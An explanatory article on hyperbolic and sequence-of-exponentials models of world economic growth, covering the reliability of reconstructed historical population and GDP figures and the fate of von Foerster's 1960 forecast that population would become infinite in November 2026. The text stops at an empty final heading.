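# Hyperbolic and piecewise-exponential models of world economic growth, and what each implies about a future singularity

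## What are the two models of long-run growth?

The world economy has grown for as long as historians can trace it, and for most of that time its growth has sped up. Economists measure its size by gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, gives a series for GWP that begins at 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE and reaches about 74 trillion in 2019, both at 1990 prices. The starting figure is a rough one that multiplies four million people by a bare living of 400 dollars a year each. Over the whole period GWP doubled between fifteen and sixteen times, or about once every 780 years on average. Roodman writes that early doublings surely took millennia, whereas the most recent took nineteen years, from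 2000 to 2019.

Two kinds of model describe this record. A hyperbolic model uses a single curve for all of history. The larger the economy gets, the faster it grows, and the same rule holds in 5000 BCE as in 1950. A sequence-of-exponentials model splits history into a few long eras, each with a steady growth rate far higher than the last. The essay *a note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, gives two possible explanations for the very fast growth since the Industrial Revolution, continuous acceleration or the emergence of a fundamentally new mode of growth. The two models can fit the past similarly but predict different futures. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas an era of steady growth continues until something ends it.

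### The growth equation

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per year. Its doubling time is how long it would take to double if the growth rate stayed where it is now, which comes to about 35 years at 2%. One equation covers both models:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is GWP and s is a constant that sets the overall speed of growth. B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly size affects growth. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is 0.5, it grows about 1.41 times as fast. If B is 0, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is s whatever the size of the economy.

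Many authors instead write the equation for the absolute increase per year, which is the growth rate times y, or s × y^(1+B). *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) uses this form, and its exponent φ equals 1 + B. A published φ of 1.5 therefore means a B of 0.5.

With B = 0 the solution is ordinary exponential growth:

y = y₀ × e^(st)

where y₀ is GWP at the start and t is the time since then. The doubling time is about 0.69/s and never changes.

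With B above 0, growth is hyperbolic (a simple hyperbola when B is exactly 1). The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow x = y^(−B) instead of y. As the economy grows, x shrinks. By the chain rule,

dx/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt

and dy/dt is s × y^(1+B). Substitute that in, and the powers of y cancel:

dx/dt = −sB

So x falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line has to hit zero, and x can be zero only if y is infinite. Since x starts at y₀^(−B) and falls at the speed sB, it gets there at the time

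t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

This is the finite-time singularity. Writing the solution in terms of it gives

y = [sB × (t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

the form that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces to a 1960 paper on population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues.

A shorter rule follows at once. The growth rate at the start, call it g, is s × y₀^B, so y₀^(−B)/s is the same thing as 1/g. Hence

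time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Neither s nor the size of the economy appears in the rule. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research project AI Impacts, provides a check. It reports that each doubling of the economy multiplies its absolute growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which means B is between 0.5 and 0.75, and that an economy growing at 1% a year is about 200 years from infinite size. The rule gives 200 years for a B of 0.5 and 133 years for 0.75, so the project's figure matches the lower value of B.

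### A worked example

Take an economy that grows at 2% a year today, with B = 1. The rule gives 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years. (At a constant 2% it would take 35, but the growth rate is climbing all the while and has reached 4% by the end.) The next doubling takes 12.5 years, then 6.25, then 3.125, each half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings remain, and together they take

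25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 50 years

With B = 0.5, the same economy reaches infinite output in 100 years. Its first four doublings take about 29, 21, 15 and 10 years. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the total time is also finite. The table compares both cases with constant growth at 2%.

| Output, as a multiple of today's | Years needed, B = 0 | Years needed, B = 0.5 | Years needed, B = 1 |
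|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 29 | 25 |
| 4 | 69 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 104 | 65 | 43.8 |
| 16 | 139 | 75 | 46.9 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 97 | 49.95 |
| infinite | never | 100 | 50 |

Most of the time before the singularity passes during the first few doublings. With B = 1, the economy takes nearly 47 years to reach sixteen times its present size, and its output becomes infinite just over three years later.

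A smaller B delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. At 2% growth, a B of 0.1 puts it 500 years away. Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that if the growth rate rises with any positive power of size, however small, the result is a finite-time singularity. The model avoids one only if B is zero or negative, where a negative B means that a larger economy grows more slowly.

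That holds as long as the growth rate depends on a power of size, but other relationships are possible. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially with time, for example from 2% now to 4% in 25 years and 8% in 50. The curve keeps accelerating but is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on feedback loops in AI research, derives a double exponential from an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level. Each doubling of the level then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Successive doubling times eventually follow roughly the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which have no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time. In the B = 1 example, the proportions are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on,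 which add up to 2.

So a record of accelerating growth does not by itself imply a singularity. There is a singularity only if all the remaining growth would take a finite amount of time. The double exponential is a narrow case, because raising the logarithm to any power above 1 produces a singularity again. But Roodman notes that the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has solutions of this kind.

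### Steady eras and jumps

The sequence-of-exponentials model comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes world output as a short series of growth modes that he calls hunting, farming and industry. In the notation above, B is 0 and the growth rate is s, which takes the value s₁ for hunting, a much larger s₂ for farming and a much larger s₃ again for industry. Within a mode, the growth rate stays the same even if the economy becomes a hundred times bigger, whereas on a hyperbola every increase in size raises the growth rate.

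A "jump" between modes can still take a long time. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* puts the change to farming at a few millennia and the change to industry at a few centuries. Each is much shorter than the time the economy had needed to double under the old mode.

With a finite number of growth modes, output never becomes infinite. After the last jump the economy grows exponentially, perhaps extremely fast, but its size on any date is finite. If there were infinitely many modes, and every mode lasted for the same number of doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the one before, each would last a hundredth as long as the one before, and the whole series would fit into a finite period. Roodman remarks that Hanson's approach, extended this way, produces a singularity out of exponentials. Hanson grants that an infinite series seems unreasonable to expect, and instead asks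 whether there might be one more mode.

### The usual chart

On ordinary axes, GWP since 10,000 BCE looks flat for millennia and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same height, exponential growth appears as a straight line. Actual GWP still curves upward on that scale, which is the simplest evidence against a single exponential.

Most of the literature also uses a logarithmic time axis. These charts place each observation by how many years it falls before a chosen future date, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the date are equally spaced. If that date is the singularity date t_c, a hyperbola becomes a straight line with a slope of −1/B. Coming ten times closer to the date then multiplies output by 10 if B = 1 and by 100 if B = 0.5. On Roodman's chart, which counts back from 2047, a straight line follows the data so closely that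 the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle ripples".

On these axes, an exponential era instead climbs steeply and then levels off, because the last decades before the reference date take up as much width as whole millennia did earlier. Several such eras make a series of waves. The growth rate stays constant within each era, so the levelling comes entirely from the axis. Hanson notes that several earlier authors drew curves of this kind beside population data, apparently without realising that they might be plain exponentials. One of them described growth followed by a period of approximate stability.

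The choice of reference date changes the shape of the plot, mainly for recent data. Hanson counts back from 2050 and calls the date "somewhat arbitrary". Moving it to 2030 hardly affects the position of the year 1, which lies about 2,000 years back either way, but the year 2000 shifts from 50 years before the date to 30. When Johansen and Sornette plotted world population against 2030, 2040 and 2050, the later dates gave a better straight line through the recent figures and a somewhat worse one through the early figures. They took this as a sign that the data only loosely constrain the date. Even a true hyperbola looks straight only if the date is right. Near the right-hand edge, it turns upward if the date is too late and flattens if it is too early.

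Plotting the growth rate against the size of the economy, both on logarithmic scales, avoids the problem because the plot doesn't use dates. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a rising straight line with slope B, and a sequence of exponentials appears as a staircase, flat within each mode and steep between modes. Hanson includes such a chart but acknowledges that growth rates are noisier than levels. AI Impacts uses a similar chart, with doubling times in place of growth rates.

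### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a hyperbolic curve has a singularity at t_c because the equation gives no finite value there. Writers on the future of technology use the word much more loosely. Sandberg collected nine meanings, including accelerating change, the emergence of intelligence beyond the human level, and a horizon past which prediction fails. Another is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he observes few people, if any, think plausible. He also complains that the shared word leads critics to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the idea as unphysical.

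The looser sense of "singularity" that matters most for economic history is the one in IEEE Spectrum, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". By that standard the agricultural and industrial revolutions were both singularities, although nothing became infinite in either. The sequence of exponentials therefore has past singularities in the loose sense but none in the mathematical sense. The hyperbola has a mathematical singularity in the future and no break in its past, so the Industrial Revolution is just a stretch of the curve where growth had become fast enough to notice.

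Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that output will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat the singularity as an idealisation that marks a coming change of regime. Some growth theorists reject any equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg finds this too strict, because forces that the equation leaves out may stop the process near the critical date, and the equation may still describe the approach well. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that an exponential model still describes that part well.

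The practical question is therefore how far an economy follows the curve before leaving it. Recent work reserves the term "explosive growth" for GWP growth above 30% a year. In the worked example with B = 1, growth reaches 30% when output is fifteen times its starting level, three years and four months before the singularity. With B = 0.5, it reaches 30% when output is 225 times its starting level, nearly seven years before the singularity. An economy that left either curve at that point would have changed radically, but its output would still be finite.

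## How reliable are the figures for past population and output?

Both models describe the same historical figures, most of which are reconstructed. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. For earlier dates, scholars estimate the population and the average output per person, then multiply them to get total output.

### Who made the numbers

The population figures for the earliest dates come from a 1960 article in *Scientific American* by the ecologist Edward Deevey. He put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He calculated these figures from assumed population densities. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land.

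The usual source for population figures from 10,000 BCE to the late Middle Ages is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined their figures with Deevey's, and most later work on long-run growth starts from the combined series.

For output, nearly everyone relies on the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose world estimates cover the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent dates. The economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) goes much further back, combining Kremer's population series with De Long's own estimates of income. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, lists only De Long's work and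 the continuation of Maddison's project as serious attempts at a long-run world series. Our World in Data's current chart, which runs from the year 1 to 2025, still draws on Maddison's data.

Roodman assembled his series from the same materials. These are nine of its dates, with money in 1990 dollars:

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Source of the income figure |
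|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | assumed subsistence |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $404 | $2.0 | interpolation |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22.2 | interpolation |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 | Maddison |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | Maddison |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | Maddison, with revisions |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | Maddison |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | Maddison |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

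### Income without records

The $400 for 10,000 BCE is Maddison's subsistence figure. For dates between then and the year 1, Roodman assumes that the logarithm of income per person rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. Population rises 42-fold over that period and income per person rises 17%, so income rises by about 3% with each doubling of population. The population of 50 million in 1000 BCE is 3.6 doublings above the 4 million of 10,000 BCE, which gives an income of $444 per person.

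GWP grows 49-fold over the same ten thousand years, and almost all of that growth comes from population. The ancient part of a GWP series is therefore nearly a population series expressed in dollars. Hanson (2000) defends this approach in a later version of his paper, arguing that if consumption per person hardly changed, a reasonable estimate of population gives a reasonable estimate of total consumption. He thinks this works until about 1500. His argument assumes a Malthusian economy, in which extra output leads to more people instead of richer ones.

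*Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian for Book and Sword, says that much historical evidence contradicts De Long's specific assumptions about the ancient world. Interpolation can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell and the method ties the two together. Roodman acknowledges this problem.

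### De Long's backward extrapolation

De Long estimated ancient incomes from a modern correlation. In Maddison's data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with another $1,165 of income per person, and the fit was close (an adjusted R² of 0.84). If the link was Malthusian, so that population growth depended on how far income exceeded subsistence, he could infer earlier incomes from population growth.

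His published figures imply an income of about $340 when the population isn't growing, plus $1,165 for each percentage point of annual population growth. Around the year 1, population in his smoothed series grew by about 0.055% a year, which adds $64 and brings income to $404.

Roodman doubts that De Long's relationship between income and population growth holds for the distant past. De Long estimated it from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern, but applied it to the millennia when that pattern was in force. Roodman also reconstructed the calculation and found several questionable choices. De Long matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. Several of the points he fitted the line to, including 1800 and 1850, were themselves imputed. He also smoothed the growth rates by averaging three neighbouring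 intervals without weighting them by length, so the thirteen years from 1 to 14 CE count as much towards the year 1 figure as the two centuries before it.

Maddison later published his own estimates for the period before 1820, and their trend differs from De Long's. Maddison has income per person falling from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. (The table has $625 because Roodman adds newer research on Western Europe.) De Long has it rising from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, then only to $512 by 1500. It's hard to know how much this difference counts against De Long's figures, since Maddison was working from assumptions too. For 1500 to 1820, De Long reports, Maddison preferred to assume no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa, 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2% in Western Europe.

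New goods make a much bigger difference. Standard measures value past output at recent prices and don't account for the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy an antibiotic or a telephone. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since then by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. This raises the estimated increase in income per person between 1800 and 2000 from about eightfold to about 34-fold.

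Roodman leaves out De Long's adjustment for quality and variety. He points out that these also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he cannot measure. Applying the whole correction after 1800 makes the modern acceleration look sharper than a consistent correction would. The choice of series affects comparisons between published results, because Hanson fitted his growth modes to De Long's adjusted series while AI Impacts used the unadjusted one. AI Impacts wrote that it found De Long's estimates plausible but had not analysed them in depth. De Long said in his introduction to a reprint of the paper in Equitable Growth (2014) that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

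### Why the sources agree

Roodman notes that published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. He adds that this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because researchers copied one another's figures, adjusted them, or extended them further back. De Long made the same point about the series he compared, writing that their closeness didn't mean they were correct, "just that they are the same".

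Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus on population growth since 1650 largely to Walter Willcox. Alexander Carr-Saunders and John Durand modified his figures, and the United Nations endorsed them in its publications. Willcox particularly wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence of the worldwide effects of European expansion, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably distorted his estimates.

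The range of published estimates in a U.S. Census Bureau table is wider, from 629 to 961 million people for 1750, when it includes the upper and lower limits that some authors give. In a copy of the table titled *Historical Estimates of World Population*, the earliest rows range from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE and from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE.

HYDE, a historical database built for climate and land-use modelling, gives error ranges for its population figures. Roodman reports them as ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000 on. With these ranges, the population for the year 1 in the table above could be anywhere between 42 and 294 million. The ranges are rough indications, since HYDE's compilers don't specify how confident they are that the true values lie inside them, and the lower limit for 10,000 BCE is zero people. They also cover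 only population, so any error in the income figures is additional.

HYDE draws on McEvedy and Jones and on Maddison for the premodern period, so it isn't an independent check on the central figures. Roodman uses HYDE's error ranges to give ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones, but avoids its population figures. Much of the detail in those figures is interpolated, and fitting a statistical model to them would count the interpolated values as extra evidence.

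### Guinnane's critique

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) makes the most detailed sceptical case in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. He examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers and concluded that for most countries before 1500 they are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones themselves wrote that there was really nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma begin in 400 BCE, though the sources they cited were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

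Where McEvedy and Jones had no evidence, they often borrowed from somewhere else. Their figure for Afghanistan is half their figure for Iran at every date before 1900. Of the 82 countries with figures for both the year 1 and the year 1000, 35% exactly double. McEvedy and Jones also inferred how many people a place could support from the kind of economy it had. Guinnane objects that this makes population a poor stand-in for economic output, because the population figure already contains a guess about the economy. Every ancient GWP estimate in the table uses population as a stand-in for output.

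In defending their world population total for the year 1, McEvedy and Jones said that a figure 100 million below the accepted one for the year 1000 "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. A growth model that fits the year 1 total is therefore partly matching the compilers' expectations. It isn't clear which of the two models benefits. Guinnane takes McEvedy and Jones to have believed in a constant growth rate until the late medieval period, which would favour a piecewise-exponential model with steady growth in the farming era. But people often call any curve that keeps getting steeper "exponential", and in that sense the choice would favour a hyperbola.

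Maddison kept most of these figures for the early years, but changed 23% of the country estimates for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Better evidence can change estimates considerably. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used births and deaths to reconstruct England's population year by year back to 1541. By their figures, the population of England and Wales shrank by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas McEvedy and Jones estimated that it grew by 0.26% a year.

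Guinnane mainly criticises research that compares countries. World totals should be somewhat more reliable, because an overestimate in one country can offset an underestimate in another. It is unclear how much this helps, since errors cancel only if they are unrelated, and a country assigned another's growth rate also takes on the errors in that rate. World totals also depend heavily on very few countries. In McEvedy and Jones's figures for the year 1000, only two countries, presumably China and India, have more than 10 million people. Guinnane cites the historian Kent Deng, who argues that McEvedy and Jones neglected usable Chinese records.

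### Genetic and radiocarbon evidence

Hanson tried to use physical evidence in place of the missing population counts for the period before 10,000 BCE. He considered Deevey's figures for that period forty-year-old speculation, and replaced them with about ten thousand people two million years ago, which John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic data, and half a million around 750,000 BCE, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss.

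Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because he didn't think the replacements were better. Genetic diversity in living people indicates the size of the breeding population they descend from, but it doesn't capture groups that died out without descendants, so the total number alive could have been much larger. Weiss instead multiplied a population density by an area, as Deevey had, and appears to have made a mistake. An area of 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives about 9.7 million people, roughly twenty times the half million he reported. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed there was an error.

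Genetic data are also weak evidence about the shape of early growth. According to Hanson, Hawks and colleagues could not reject exponential growth from two million years ago until 10,000 BCE. With evidence that sparse, they might also have been unable to reject many other paths.

Radiocarbon dating covers roughly the last 50,000 years. Archaeologists count a region's dated samples of charcoal, bone and seeds from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. These counts give only relative population sizes. Archaeologists can use them to estimate that a region's population tripled over a thousand years, but not whether it grew from ten thousand to thirty thousand or from a million to three million.

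Counts of radiocarbon dates have their own biases. Older remains have had longer to decay, which makes a constant population look like a growing one. Archaeologists dig far more in some places than in others and favour some periods. Converting radiocarbon years to calendar years can also create or hide short-lived peaks, because the conversion is uneven. Still, these counts do not depend on McEvedy and Jones, so they are useful for studying when changes occurred within a region, such as accelerations that followed the arrival of farming. Adding the regions into a world total would require knowing how many people each count represents. Neither genetic nor radiocarbon data provide a figure for income.

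### What a 50% error does

An error of 50% in the year 1 is well within HYDE's range. Suppose that GWP in 1000 BCE and 1000 CE is exactly right, and only the figure in between is wrong:

| GWP in the year 1 | Annual growth, 1000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 CE to 1000 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% lower ($39.2 billion) | 0.057% | 0.112% |
| as in the series ($78.4 billion) | 0.126% | 0.043% |
| 50% higher ($117.6 billion) | 0.167% | 0.002% |

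In the current series, growth slows by two-thirds after the year 1. If the true figure for that year was half the estimate, growth doubled instead, and if it was 50% higher than the estimate, growth almost stopped for a thousand years.

If a figure is too high or too low by a factor of k, the growth rate on either side of it is off by ln(k) divided by the number of years in the interval. For a factor of two, that is 0.07 percentage points a year over a millennium and 0.7 over a century. Preindustrial growth was mostly around 0.1% a year or less, so the error can be as large as the growth rate itself.

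Errors in the estimates matter less over longer intervals. GWP grew by an average of 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, 0.12% from then until 1820, and 2.3% from 1820 to 2019. Halving the year 1 figure changes the first two rates to 0.03% and 0.16%. Raising it by half changes them to 0.04% and 0.10%. Either way, growth is faster in each period than in the one before.

### Which facts survive

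The estimate of very slow growth in the hunting era is reliable because the era was so long. Deevey's figures imply that population grew by about 0.0005% a year between 300,000 and 10,000 BCE, and a tenfold error in either population figure would still leave the rate below 0.002%. The evidence for a break in growth rates after 1820 is just as reliable. Since then, population has grown by about 1% a year and income per person by about 1.3%, and the errors in the data are far too small to explain the change.

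Acceleration between the start of farming and 1820 is likely but less certain. It is smallest if we combine the lowest published population for 10,000 BCE, 1 million, with the top of HYDE's range for the year 1, 294 million. Population growth then averages 0.057% a year before the year 1 and 0.070% from then until 1820, which is hardly an acceleration. But this result requires two large errors in opposite directions.

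These figures are too unreliable to show whether growth within the farming era rose steadily, stalled for centuries or moved in steps, and the apparent slowdown after the year 1 could be an artefact. Roodman tested his model by shifting all the figures towards the edges of HYDE's ranges, and his estimate of B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But he shifted them all in the same direction, which is a milder test than letting neighbouring figures err in opposite directions.

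Even the abruptness of the Industrial Revolution is in doubt at the world level, because it depends on the estimate of GWP in 1700. In the series, GWP grows by 0.19% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.52% a year from 1700 to 1820. If the true figure for 1700 was 25% higher, the two rates are 0.30% and 0.33%, which are almost the same. If it was 25% lower, they are 0.04% and 0.76%, and the growth rate rose eighteenfold.

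## What happened to the first hyperbolic forecast?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the first hyperbolic forecast in *Doomsday*, using population data alone. They fitted a single hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### People as a coalition

Their argument starts with births and deaths. If each person has the same average chance of having a child or dying in a given year, population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add that crowding slows growth, so that numbers follow an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. Experimenters had found that pattern among fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted it for creatures that can only compete with each other. But people can communicate, and so they can form coalitions. In the extreme case,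 the whole population acts as "a single person playing a two-person game with nature as its opponent". A larger population then makes a stronger coalition, and its growth rate rises with its size:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is population, and a and k are constants to be estimated. This is the growth equation from the first section with population in place of GWP, and B is 1/k. The coalition argument is a reason to expect a positive B, but it doesn't explain why growth should follow a power of population, or which power. The only support they offered was a sentence about social organisation, cities and mass communication.

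### The fitted formula

Their fit gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. They put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. B is therefore about 1.01, almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960. (They also gave the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left, which looks like a slip, since their own equation gives 0.50.)

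The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but two decimal places can't separate the 13th from the days around it. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. With an uncertainty of 5.5 years, the exact day had no statistical meaning. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his co-authors chose the date informally and then fitted the other two constants around it, but they reported all three as the result of a least-squares fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

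The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7%, but this close fit depended partly on the population estimates in 1950s reference books. The gap is wider with the population series Roodman used, shown in the previous section. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, 187 million for 1000 and 913 million for 1820, whereas Roodman's figures are 168 million, 265 million and 1,042 million.

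Von Foerster and colleagues were confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation and could get within about ten years. But that 4% is a share of calendar time, and in that time the formula has the population growing from three billion to infinity.

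### Prediction and outcome

The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with later estimates. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, Keyfitz (1977) described world population as just passing 4 billion, and Wyman puts it at close to 6.1 billion in 2000. The figures for 1960 and 2020 are rounded UN estimates. The November 2026 figure adds two years of growth at just under 1% a year to the UN's 2024 estimate of about 8.2 billion.

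| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% higher |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 11% higher |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% lower |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | |

For three decades the forecast was too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited by IBTimes UK, says it fell behind around 1993. The formula also implies that population fell below the forecast at about that time.

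Professional demographers' projections had also been too low, and by much more. Wyman writes that world population grew three and a half times as fast as two prominent projections from 1945 implied. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the hyperbola was still closer to the actual population than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

The problem was visible in the growth rate much earlier than in the population total. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* (Golosovsky, 2010) puts the peak growth rate at about 2.1% in 1962, less than two years after the forecast came out and well above the curve's 1.5% at that point. The actual rate then fell, while the curve's rate kept climbing, to 1.9% in 1975, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. But population had built up a lead over the curve by the mid-1970s, and the curve did not catch up for almost twenty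 more years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well long after growth had stopped accelerating. A model of GWP can likewise match the level of output while getting the growth rate wrong.

### Objections and replies

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the forecast soon after it appeared. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), an exchange of letters in *Science*, ran to eleven pages and included a reply from the three forecasters. According to IBTimes UK's summary, one objection was that the model neglected practical limits on how fast people can multiply.

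A rough calculation supports this objection. A population with fifty births a year per thousand people, a very high rate, would grow by only 5% a year even if nobody died. The growth rate given by the formula passes 5% in 2007 and reaches 10% in 2017. Following the curve would have required more births than women could plausibly have had, however much technology increased the food supply.

The authors replied again in June 1961 and in April 1962, the last time under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a calculation of what would happen if a trend continued, whereas a forecast is a claim that it will happen. Their 1960 subtitle was a projection that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But in the text they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population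 for at least three more generations, and they wrote that they could predict the date to within about ten years. The critics therefore had good reason to treat the paper as a forecast.

### What the authors meant by doomsday

Von Foerster and colleagues defined doomsday as the date when the population, N, goes to infinity and "annihilates itself". They joked that our great-great-grandchildren wouldn't starve but would be "squeezed to death". *Science News* took "annihilates itself" literally, with the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction.

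The authors end the 1960 article by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding population steady by matching births to deaths. They estimated that this required halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. They expected the task to get harder every year, because the gap between births and deaths would keep widening. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and it fell without any single control mechanism. Population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen too.

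*November 13 doomsday prediction* (The News International, 2026) reports MacEachern's view that the article was a kind of trick, in which von Foerster, a former stage magician, wrapped rigorous science in an absurd title and conclusion to draw attention to a serious matter. That fits the jokes and the birthday. It fits less well with the authors' long defence of the work in *Science*, though they could have meant the curve seriously and the date as a joke.

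When the day came, most of the coverage explained why nothing had happened. The economist Javier Birchenall called the projection a provocative warning and said the figures had made sense until around the 1980s, according to IBTimes UK. The demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. Several reports noted that economists now worry more about too few births, since the UN expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall. Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) reported that people on TikTok were calling a Microsoft Outlook outage the predicted catastrophe.

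### Kapitza removes the infinity

Several later authors, many of them physicists, kept the hyperbola for the past but changed how it ends. The physicist Sergey Kapitza did this in 1996 by adding one term. On a simple hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t_c − t)², where C is a constant, and it grows without limit as t approaches t_c. Kapitza's version, in Golosovsky's account, is

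people added per year = C / ((t_c − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is about 45 years, which Kapitza took as the lifespan of a generation. Five hundred years before t_c, the extra term changes the result by less than 1%, but near t_c it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The yearly increase peaks at C/τ² and then declines as gradually as it rose, and population levels off at πC/τ.

With a C of 180 billion, close to the 1960 value, growth peaks at 89 million people a year and the final population is 12.6 billion. Population in the table grew by an average of 90 million a year between 2000 and 2020, so the size of the peak is realistic. But the curve reaches half its final level at t_c, so t_c has to be around 2000, when there were about 6 billion people, instead of 2026. In *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, Kapitza (2006) expected population to stabilise at 10 to 12 billion. His curve never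 turns down, unlike the UN projection.

Kapitza explained the acceleration much as von Foerster had. People exchange information, mainly through language, and he assumed that the effect of this exchange on growth is proportional to the square of the world's population. The slowdown is harder to explain. Golosovsky finds Kapitza's equation mathematically appealing but says it leaves unclear why growth peaked. Kapitza also knew that growth had already peaked when he proposed the equation, so the real test is whether population levels off where he predicted.

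### Johansen and Sornette's oscillations

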